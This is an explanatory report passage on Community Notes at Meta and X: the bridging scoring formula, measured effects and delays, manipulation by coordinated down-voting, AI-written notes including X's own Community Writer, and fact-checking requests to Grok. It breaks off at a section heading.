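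The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day. Its co-chairs urged Meta not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for factchecking" and noted that some of the 16 countries have the risk factors the Board had listed. They had not yet received Meta's first report on its criteria. They asked Meta to review how notes had performed in the United States and release the data before going further. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes the IFCN's examples of unsuitable countries, including Nicaragua, which has abolished elections and detains dissidents. Notes are hidden during the test, so they cannot mislead readers, but contributors there could already be at risk if the authorities identified them. The Board had wanted Meta to prove that it could protect contributors' privacy before entering such countries.

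The Board's main argument against replacement is that notes often rely on fact-checks as sources, so contributors will have less to cite if Meta stops paying fact-checkers. *Community Notes* reports that in the IFCN's survey for 2024, 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to reduce their output because of Meta's decision to end its partnership, and 8% thought they might close. The IFCN and LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, have a financial interest in the outcome, since 14 organisations in the region take part in Meta's programme. The Board has no such interest, and Meta itself told the Board that fact-checking and notes are "fundamentally different".

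Meta did not answer the criticism directly. Its spokesperson told Engadget that there were "no changes to our third-party fact checking program at this time". Meta has renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, with less funding.

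## Community Notes on X: how notes are chosen and what they achieve

Meta took the design of its notes from X, which has had them since it was Twitter. Users write notes correcting one another's posts and rate the notes, and a formula that X publishes determines which ones everybody sees. A visible note roughly halves a misleading post's later reposts. But about nine in ten proposed notes never become visible, and those that do usually appear after the post has had most of its reposts.

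### From counting votes to finding agreement

Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 as an American pilot called Birdwatch. At first, it recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". An organised group could get a note recommended by rating it in large numbers. Contributors also tended to rate along party lines, and Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, attribute the change of method to this tendency.

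Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who all worked at Twitter, set out the new method in *Birdwatch*. Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0 if not, and nothing if the rater never rated it. Most cells are empty, since the median note in the pilot had four ratings. The method searches for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells under this formula:

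predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept is how generous a given rater is. The factors represent viewpoint. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down if the signs differ. The note intercept is the remaining approval that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. In the 2022 paper, a note appears in public if its intercept is at least 0.40 and is labeled "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between are labeled "needs more ratings" and stay out of public view.

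The algorithm derives its factors from rating patterns alone, without information about who is on the left or the right, but they do seem to track politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared these factors with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries, using all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, and concluded that the algorithm captures the main political divide.

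### Nine votes to one

Suppose two contributors write notes on the flu-vaccine post. One writes Note A, calling the poster a liar. The other writes Note B, explaining that the children in the study were already in hospital. Assume that the overall mean is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous (so their intercepts are 0), and that raters on one side of politics have a factor of +1 and those on the other side −1.

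Nine raters on the plus side give Note A a 1, and a single rater on the minus side gives it a 0. Its average is 0.9, so the old 84% rule would have let it through. Under the new formula, the note's intercept and factor have to fit both sides:

plus side: 0.3 + intercept + factor = 1

minus side: 0.3 + intercept − factor = 0

Adding the equations gives 0.6 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.2 and the factor is 0.5. The note stays hidden because its intercept is below 0.40.

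Note B's ratings average 0.8 on both sides, which gives it a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.5. The public now sees the note, which the old rule would have rejected.

In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' averages, minus 0.3. Note A's intercept is the same whether nine people or nine thousand on the plus side like it. If everyone on one side likes a note, at least 40% of the raters on the other side must like it too before it appears.

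The example leaves out regularisation, a part of the method that matters most when the ratings come from one side only. Suppose ten plus-side raters all give a note a 1 and nobody on the minus side rates it. The intercept and factor then only have to add up to 0.7. An intercept of 0.7 and a factor of 0 would fit perfectly, and so would the reverse, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the note is good or merely partisan. Regularisation adds a penalty for large numbers, equal to 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty is smallest when five-sixths of the approval goes into the factor, which leaves an intercept of about 0.1, and the note stays hidden. In effect, X attributes approval to shared viewpoint until people on the other side show otherwise. The penalty shrinks every intercept, so Note B would score somewhat under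 0.5.

Wojcik and colleagues chose this to keep bad notes off the site, even if some good ones were not shown, because a bad public note would hurt the programme's reputation.

After a first run, the method also drops anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then runs again. In the pilot, this removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. X's documentation page *Contributor helpfulness scores* adds that a newcomer's ratings may count only after they have made ten. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, contributors also earn a score that rises when their rating agrees with a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they need a score of 5 before they can write notes. A contributor who wants influence therefore does best by guessing which notes will win broad agreement, and these are usually, but not always, the accurate ones.

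X has since added tests to supplement the formula. According to X's documentation from March 2025, every note that qualifies now waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. A second model, which checks for signs that a note will later lose its status, can delay it for up to 180 minutes. X also applies a stricter standard to notes that raters mark as incorrect surprisingly often, and rejects those that raters on both sides dislike. The original formula still ultimately determines whether a note appears.

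### What a visible note does

Twitter's first evidence came from surveys of users who were not part of the pilot. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed some people a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note that had scored well. Those who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In another group asked to judge the notes, 64% found them helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans.

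That gap between the parties would have been wider without bridging. An earlier survey, in December 2021, compared notes chosen by the bridging formula with notes chosen by simpler methods such as the 84% vote. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points. The Republican result is probably the most important number in the paper, because the programme's main appeal is that it can win over people who distrust fact-checkers. It fits with the later experiment in which user notes with explanations earned slightly more trust than flags alone.

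Twitter was testing its own product, though. The surveys also showed people only misleading tweets, so they can't measure discernment. Oddly, the notes made no significant difference when the survey asked whether the tweet was *accurate* instead of whether people agreed with its claim. The researchers guess that people can accept that a particular claim is wrong and still feel that the tweet conveys some larger truth.

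The best independent evidence is from a 2025 PNAS paper by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Between March and June 2023 they tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes, checking views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes for three weeks. Notes became visible on 6,757 of the posts (16.9%).

To estimate how each noted post would have done without its note, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of posts whose notes never passed, chosen so that its views, likes and reposts had grown in step with the real post's until the note appeared. They attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than its control, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views.

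Posts whose notes failed may be less misleading than posts whose notes passed, which would make them a poor comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and the results barely changed. They also ran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour, as expected if the method was sound. Similarly, Twitter's own randomised test found that users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

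Notes shortened chains of reposts more than the drop in the number of reposts alone would explain. This suggests that notes deter strangers who see a post through reposts more than they deter the author's followers. Notes also cut later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1% and of left-leaning posts by 41.8%. Slaughter and colleagues had reason to expect a larger effect on left-leaning posts, since Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful. This difference in effect is only a correlation, and the two kinds of post may differ in other ways.

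People are also more likely to retract a misleading post once the correction is public, according to research announced in INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026). beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. For some posts, deletion may matter more than the drop in reposts, because a deleted post can't mislead anyone new.

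### Three-quarters of the reposts come first

All of these effects start when the note appears. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues found much smaller reductions of 11.6% in reposts, 13.3% in likes and 5.5% in views. The reductions are smaller because notes arrive late. If a 46.1% cut in reposts after the note amounts to an 11.6% cut overall, then about three-quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

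The researchers split the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to arrive.

| Time from post to note | Cut in reposts after the note | Cut in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes added after two days had almost no effect on reposts, and the posts that received them gained 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than their controls. The notes may have drawn attention to posts people had stopped reading.

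Notes take time to appear because someone has to notice the post and write the note, and enough people have to rate it, including some from the other side. Viral posts often reach the author's sympathisers first, so raters from the other side may be slow to turn up. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found in seven months of data that human-written notes took a median of 6.3 hours to reach a verdict, and that each successful one used up 908 ratings. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, put the median lag at more than 15 hours. In a sample of false posts about hurricanes, it found notes on only 10%, after an average of 46 hours.

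This explains how notes can work while the programme as a whole achieves little. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that reposts and likes of misleading tweets fell as Twitter extended the feature to more users, and suggested that notes came too late for the early, most viral stage. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues are compatible with that. A cut of 11.6% on the 16.9% of posts that got a note comes to about 2% across all the posts for which someone proposed one, assuming that noted posts were about as popular as the rest. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in noisy, platform-wide data.

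Both sets of data are old, and X has sped things up since 2023. It scores notes more often, and it automatically adds an existing note to other posts that use the same image or link. According to a public comment that the Oversight Board published in 2025, outside criticism of the delays prompted X to pilot a new way of scoring notes that November. In the meantime, however, X also added a 30-minute wait, which slows notes down, because some were appearing and then vanishing when later ratings came in.

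### The notes nobody sees

Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, from a Canadian university group that follows the programme through X's public data, reports that 10.9% of proposed notes are visible. This figure does not measure how many misleading posts get a visible note, because some hidden notes are wrong, some duplicate a better note on the same post, and some were proposed for posts that needed no correction.

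Measuring coverage, the share of false posts that get a note, would require access to every post on X and a reliable way of identifying the misleading ones, as Slaughter and colleagues point out. The available figures come from selected samples instead. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading posts about the US elections and found that 209 of them, or 74%, showed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). Mantzarlis checked posts that AFP had debunked and found notes on about a fifth. Most of the false posts in both samples had no note, but the samples lean towards claims prominent enough for a professional to notice, and often towards politics, so they can't give the rate for X as a whole.

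The clearest single case is a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, described in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026). On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automatic feed updated its totals in two steps, a minute apart. The first step added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. The second added votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across both steps, more than either of his main rivals. But someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts then claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes and that the count was rigged.

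The claim was easy to check. The county published its results, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, looked at the records and called the claim false. DiResta searched X's public data and found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts making the claim. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate. X showed none of the 60, and the posts drew about 25 million views. The dashboard classed nearly all of the notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. DiResta concludes that when one party wants to believe a claim, disagreement along party lines can amount to a veto.

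In the worked example, a note stays hidden if everyone on one side approves of it but fewer than 40% on the other side do, however good its evidence. This gives each side a veto, which the formula can't prevent because it uses only ratings. An accurate note that one side refuses to accept can get the same ratings as a partisan note that one side rightly rejects. Telling them apart requires someone to check the county's records, and X has chosen not to give anyone that job.

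Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue more generally that the system under-moderates the most polarising posts by design, and that this creates risks for elections. In X's defence, the absence of a note doesn't imply that a post is true, and a programme that published notes over one party's objections would soon lose that party's trust, as the fact-checkers did. Showing more draft notes would also spread more errors, because some drafts are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note claiming that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was recent and the note was never approved, but a screenshot of the draft circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post.

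The design works best on non-partisan posts, where readers need it least. DiResta says notes handle scams, AI-generated images, miracle cures and out-of-context videos well, since no party has a stake in them. She supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking and blames Musk and Zuckerberg for presenting the two as rivals.

### The midterms and the 93.1% figure

X mattered more than usual in the autumn of 2026. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who called X the go-to place for Trump's supporters to look for examples of voter fraud. Trump had offered $1 million for tips that led to a conviction.

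On 21 October, NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) adds that only 13 of the posts had a note, and that at least four false claims by Musk had none. The wording suggests a share of claims, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes a share of sampled posts. If so, 13 posts with notes would imply a sample of about 190.

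That is a small sample. If the posts had been chosen at random, the true share with notes could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. They weren't, and many of them presumably repeated the same claims. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's election tracker had counted 382 appearances of only 27 false claims across 12 platforms. If X's raters had agreed on notes for two or three of the most repeated claims, the measured share could have been quite different.

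NewsGuard also has something to gain. The site that hosts its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* advertises reliability ratings for news sources, a catalogue of false claims and a monitoring service for brands. A platform that decides volunteers can't do the job is a possible customer. None of this makes the finding wrong, and the finding is consistent with the 2024 count and the Los Angeles case. It is fair evidence that most false election posts on X went uncorrected, though weak evidence for the exact number.

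### Voting a note down

Bridging makes it hard for an organised group to force a note onto a post. Once one side favours the note, more votes from that side add nothing, so the group would need accounts with a history of rating like the other side. Taking a note down is easier. Suppose ten raters on each side have judged Note B, and eight on each side found it helpful. If four more minus-side raters all voted "not helpful", that side's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.57 and the intercept from 0.5 to 0.39, and the note would disappear.

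Some accounts seem to organize their followers to vote notes down. Columbia University's Tow Center found that a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra had asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate a note as not helpful. The note corrected the account's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. It became visible about three hours after its author proposed it and lost that status about a day after the appeal, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Tow Center found at least 20 other appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, and the article clearly shows only one note losing its status, but the tactic takes almost no effort.

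Contributors can bias the system without coordinating. Wojcik and colleagues cite research showing that Birdwatch contributors preferred to rate posts from the other side of politics and left their own side's posts alone. The formula corrects for how people vote on the notes they see, but it can't make up for notes that nobody wrote or ratings from people who chose not to rate.

X's main answer is to publish its scoring code and every note, rating and contributor record, updated daily, and to invite anyone to audit them. Meta offers nothing comparable. DiResta's count of the Los Angeles notes and the research on 13 countries both depended on X's public data. Outsiders can also run the code on the data to check that the notes X displays are the ones the formula picked.

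Detecting manipulation doesn't undo it. When Wojcik and colleagues wrote, Twitter withheld ratings for 48 hours, longer than most posts circulate, so that raters couldn't copy one another. The data can reveal a sudden burst of hostile ratings, but reporters had to read Telegram to find out who had asked for them. X treats such bursts as one sign that a note may lose its status, but the model that uses those signs can only delay a note, not discount the votes.

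### What users decide and what X decides

Users choose which posts to challenge, write the notes and rate them. Automated accounts now write some of the notes, but *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), which has co-authors from X's team, argues that only people should rate them.

X decides the rest, including who can join, the 0.40 threshold, the size of the penalties, which raters to drop and how long a note must wait. Each of these settings shifts the balance between hiding good notes and showing bad ones. If X lowered the threshold from 0.40 to 0.15, the public would see Note A as well as Note B. X's engineers develop the scoring code internally and copy it to the public site whenever they change it. The company has said it will consider outsiders' ideas for other scoring methods, but not yet changes to the core algorithm.

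Musk says that notes apply to him like anyone else. No source here shows X tampering with a note to protect him, and the published code and data would make that risky. He could still openly change the rules or end the programme, and users would have no say. A reader in Los Angeles who wanted to see any note that cited the county's results had no setting for that. Contributors could read all 60 drafts, but everybody else saw the posts without them.

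## AI-written notes on X

Volunteers on X often write their corrections too late, and for many misleading posts nobody writes one at all. Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI note writers, automated accounts that draft Community Notes with an LLM. Human contributors rate these drafts, and X applies the same bridging formula to them as to any other note. X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did before AI note writers, but six accounts run by the company itself wrote 55% of all visible notes in September 2026.

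### How a bot earns the right to write

X announced its scheme for AI-written notes in July 2025. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes X's promise that an AI note would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives". In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Experts warn X's AI fact checkers could fuel misinformation* (2025), Damian Collins, a former UK technology minister, accuses the company of "leaving it to bots to edit the news".

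Developers connect their programs to X through an application programming interface (API), which lets pieces of software exchange data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain how the API works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They are engineers at SpaceXAI, which runs both X and the chatbot Grok.

AI note writers can only write about posts supplied by X's API. These are posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. X sorts them into four feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each questioned by several users, and the largest has about 24,000, some with only one request or question. It takes time for several users to question a post, so the median post is more than ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed, compared with about three hours for the largest. Late notes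 achieve little, so the large feeds are more valuable, but X opens them only to writers with a good record.

A new AI writer starts in a test mode, where contributors don't see its notes. X checks the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. X also scores the notes with ClaimOpinion, a small language model that it trained on past ratings. ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will like a note, based on how well the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that had begun this process by June 2026, 32 later published a note for rating.

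After that, the number of notes a writer may publish depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes

The main version of this calculation leaves out notes that hardly anyone has rated. Suppose raters have considered 100 of a bot's notes. If 15 appeared and raters rejected 5, the hit rate is 10% and the bot may publish 50 notes a day. If 22 appeared and raters rejected 2, the hit rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500. Doubling the hit rate here multiplies the limit by ten, so developers benefit from predicting what raters will approve.

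### From a request to a rating

Most developers keep their methods private, but Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT published theirs in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. If a user requested a note on the flu-vaccine post, Li and Bakker's program would first collect the post's text, its posting time, any post it quotes and any pictures. A Grok model would then search the web and X for evidence, and would have to find a study that the post doesn't name. The model is instructed to look for sources from across the political spectrum, and for background on the author and the replies, which can show that a post is a joke.

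A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, used the evidence to judge whether each post needed a note. It dropped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% for lack of evidence, and wrote notes for the rest. The program checked each note's length, ClaimOpinion score and links before submitting it. X labels these notes as AI-generated on the form that raters see, and contributors' ratings determine whether they are shown.

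The link check only confirms that a page exists. If the program had found the right flu study but repeated the post's misreading of it, the note would have passed every automatic check, and only a rater who opened the study would have caught the mistake.

### Raters like AI notes slightly more

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes by 42,521 contributors.

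Human notes became visible more often than the bot's (18.0% against 13.1%), but X at that time released a post to bots only after enough users had flagged it. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes were older than the AI ones. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51. X's formula penalises notes with few ratings, so a good note that arrives late can fail to become visible. Raters may also have learned something from one note before judging the other.

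Li and Bakker compared individual ratings of AI and human notes, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This difference matters more than the overall average because a note needs approval from both sides to appear.

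Next, the researchers kept only the contributors who had rated every note on a given post, and ran X's formula on those ratings alone. The AI notes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. So few ratings remained that only about 2% of either kind would have become visible, with no significant difference between them. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

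R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes European-style rules for content moderation, reported a much larger advantage. It examined all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became visible, against 8.9% of human notes. R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", which counts only notes that raters clearly accepted or rejected:

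verdict success rate = notes shown / (notes shown + notes rejected)

AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. Even among political notes, on which raters often fail to agree, 15.8% of AI notes appeared, compared with 5.7% of human notes.

The choice of posts probably explains much of this. Bots work from lists of posts that users already want corrected, while people can write about any post. On the posts that Li and Bakker's bot chose, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, the same as R Street's figure for AI notes overall. People also write notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which bots can't do, and these made up about 18% of human notes. Even if none of them appeared, leaving them out would raise the human success rate only to about 11%.

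R Street estimated that if contributors rated the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, about 6,200 more would appear. The estimate assumes these notes are as good as the ones that got enough ratings. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can choose not to rate a note they don't find helpful, so the notes with too few ratings are probably worse.

In Li and Bakker's study, raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes (58% against 51%), and a smaller share of their criticisms of AI notes were for being argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). They criticised AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate (24% and 23%). These figures reflect raters' opinions and don't measure the notes' accuracy.

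### Corrections nobody needed, and some that were wrong

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. R Street found this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only making a joke. Another said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. R Street estimates that contributors spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes they judged unnecessary.

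Other notes were false. A bot with the randomly assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that misdated MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston in October 2025. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the draft in a post that he later deleted. The bot posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake, according to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), from Columbia Journalism Review. Another AI note stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and a third called him a "private citizen". The LLMs behind these two notes probably relied on old training data.

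Raters kept all three notes from being shown publicly. But more than a million contributors can see drafts, and any of them can share a screenshot that may not show the note is only a proposal. Bots add many more drafts that could be shared this way.

Bots also struggle to reach the best evidence. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a note writer that DiResta built for the 2026 midterms. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials sometimes answer rumours on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but her bot can't unless she pays for access. The bot often has to wait for a journalist to publish the same facts elsewhere. DiResta approves each note herself before it goes to raters.

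### Notes that contributors help Grok rewrite

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok reads the post, its comments and any existing notes, and writes a draft. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Grok then selects which suggestions to adopt and may publish a new version, which contributors rate again. The note becomes final after two weeks without a change.

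In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of AI-written notes on X up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts. About 40% of people's suggestions disputed a claim, and a fifth were about whether the post needed a note. The revised notes incorporated 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but hardly any that expressed a moral opinion. Final versions scored significantly better than first drafts.

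But only 1.8% of collaborative notes became visible, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and a note needs about ten to have a realistic chance of appearing. Only 41% of those who rated a note's first version rated the second. However, about three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so contributors may have been covering posts that bots and lone writers had passed over.

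This arrangement gives contributors less control than it seems to. Anyone can suggest a sentence, but Grok generates the wording and SpaceXAI controls Grok. Contributors can still vote the result down.

### X becomes the main writer

The first AI note writers came from outside X. The developer Nathan Young reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had more than 700,000 views in three weeks. Columbia Journalism Review found that eight bots were writing 5% to 10% of each day's visible notes in November 2025. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle had by then published 1,143 notes since September, more than any other contributor.

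Indicator reported that eight bots wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes showed that people valued them.

The description turned out to be wrong. In September, Miller and colleagues disclosed that the API's largest user was X's own program, the Community Writer, and X published the program's code with a list of the accounts it had used. DiResta (2026) and two Indicator journalists calculated in *Briefing* that six accounts running the Community Writer had written more than 90% of that month's AI notes. Until the disclosure, raters could see that a note was AI-generated but not that X had written it.

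The Community Writer works much like Li and Bakker's program but has more filters and far more output. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note and drops most of the posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post, and each write up to three drafts. Other models reject drafts that raters seem likely to dislike, and one compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, which is a stronger test than checking that a link works. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute, starting from the third, and deletes notes that look likely to fail.

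In four weeks of June 2026, one leading AI note-writing bot drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X showed about 3,600. Those made up 52% of all visible notes, though the bot's notes received only 22% of all ratings, partly because it withdraws so many of them early. DiResta and her co-authors found that about 9% of its submitted notes were shown, counting those it deleted. That rate is similar to those of other leading bots and below those of some of the most prolific human writers.

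X's engineers argue that the company competes on equal terms because its Community Writer uses the public API, had to earn the right to write notes and has the same limits as anyone else's bot. DiResta and her co-authors reply that X has advantages the rules don't cover. Outsiders have to pay to use Grok or to search X, where the best evidence often is, while X's engineers can do both for free. Li and Bakker, whose budget for LLM use determined how many notes they could write, published 1,614 in three months. X also forbids developers to train foundation or frontier models on its content, but one of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok had extra training on Community Notes data.

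Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to what people write. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only AI-written proposals, and 30% had only human ones. They take the first figure to mean that people saw the AI note and did not want to write another. Their own growth figure suggests that bots have also displaced some human notes. For every 100 notes a day that X showed before the first bot arrived, it showed 186 by September 2026. X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, which leaves at most 84 for everyone else. Visible notes by human writers thus fell by at least 16%. R Street found human output steady up to March, so the fall is probably recent. Its cause is unclear, though contributors may see less point in writing when a bot has already submitted a note.

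### What the raters can and can't stop

Human rating still protects readers from bad notes. In June, raters passed about 4,000 of the 40,000 notes that X's program submitted. A note that supported Musk's politics would need approval from people who usually disagree with him, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Outsiders could catch X favouring its own notes by rerunning the public scoring code, and X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts. Without AI, most of the extra notes would not exist, and many false posts would have stayed uncorrected.

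Raters can only judge notes that someone submits. If X instructed its program to skip posts by Musk or a large advertiser, every note it did publish could still be accurate and pass fairly, and the missing notes would look normal because most misleading posts have no note. There is no evidence that X has done this. Other writers could fill the gap, but they become less likely to as X's share of notes grows and volunteers drop out.

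Some notes could also go unwritten without anyone intending it. The model that chooses posts uses, among other things, how earlier notes on the same author fared. If an author's followers reliably vote notes down, the model could learn to predict that notes on that author's posts will fail. The deadlock over the Los Angeles election rumour left about fifty accurate draft notes in the public data, where DiResta could count them. A program that predicted the deadlock would have written no notes and left much less evidence. X limits this risk by skipping the prediction step for posts in the smallest feed, where demand for a note is strongest.

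X also sets the rules for its competitors, including which posts they receive, how many notes they may publish and what access costs, and it can change these rules at short notice. Raters have limited time, and a note can appear to millions of people after about ten ratings. Belanger (2025), in *Everything that could go wrong with X's new AI-written community notes*, reported that X had acknowledged from the start that AI notes could damage trust in the programme.

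The raters are therefore good at stopping an owner from slanting the notes with false claims, but weak at stopping one from doing so by choosing which posts get notes. Several strong AI writers with different owners would help more than any change to the scoring formula, since one could cover what another left out. X could make that easier by giving established outside writers free search of its posts. Writers could also publish which posts they decline to correct. The journalist Alex Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* partly does this by publishing every step his bot takes on posts about US politics.

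X lets readers who doubt a Community Writer note check it by asking Grok about the post, but Grok's answer comes from the same family of models that wrote the note.

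## Asking Grok whether a post is true

X users who doubt a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually posts an answer underneath within a few minutes. Readers choose which posts Grok checks, whereas a Community Note appears only if a volunteer or a bot chose to write one. The company that owns both X and Grok controls the model, the sources it searches and the instructions it follows. Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers nearly as often as the professionals match one another. In 2025, though, changes to its instructions repeatedly altered its answers on political subjects, and readers had no say in those changes.

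### Half the questions are about true posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, both of which answer when tagged. Indicator reports that 447,083 posts tagged Grok to request a fact-check between March and September 2025. Other ways of asking, together with requests to Perplexity, brought the total to almost 1.4 million. Later versions of the paper put the total at 1.67 million and then 1.56 million, so the figure depends on what counts as a request. These requests made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

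Use has probably grown since. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) took a 10% sample of the replies that asked Grok "is this true" or used a similar phrase in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies about 480,000 over the two months.

Among the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Readers had already picked out these posts as doubtful, so Grok's "false" verdicts are more trustworthy than those of an equally accurate checker that scans a whole feed.

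The 51.4% share of true posts relies on Grok's own verdicts, so Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models judge 600 of the cases again. Where the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using the Perplexity model's verdicts as the reference gave almost the same share of true posts, 50.2%.

Grok can tell readers that a post they doubt is accurate, which Community Notes cannot do. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes supporting the questioned posts, and raters called them helpful more often than notes criticising the posts. But X's published code prevents supporting notes from being displayed, whatever their score.

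### A fast answer that few people see

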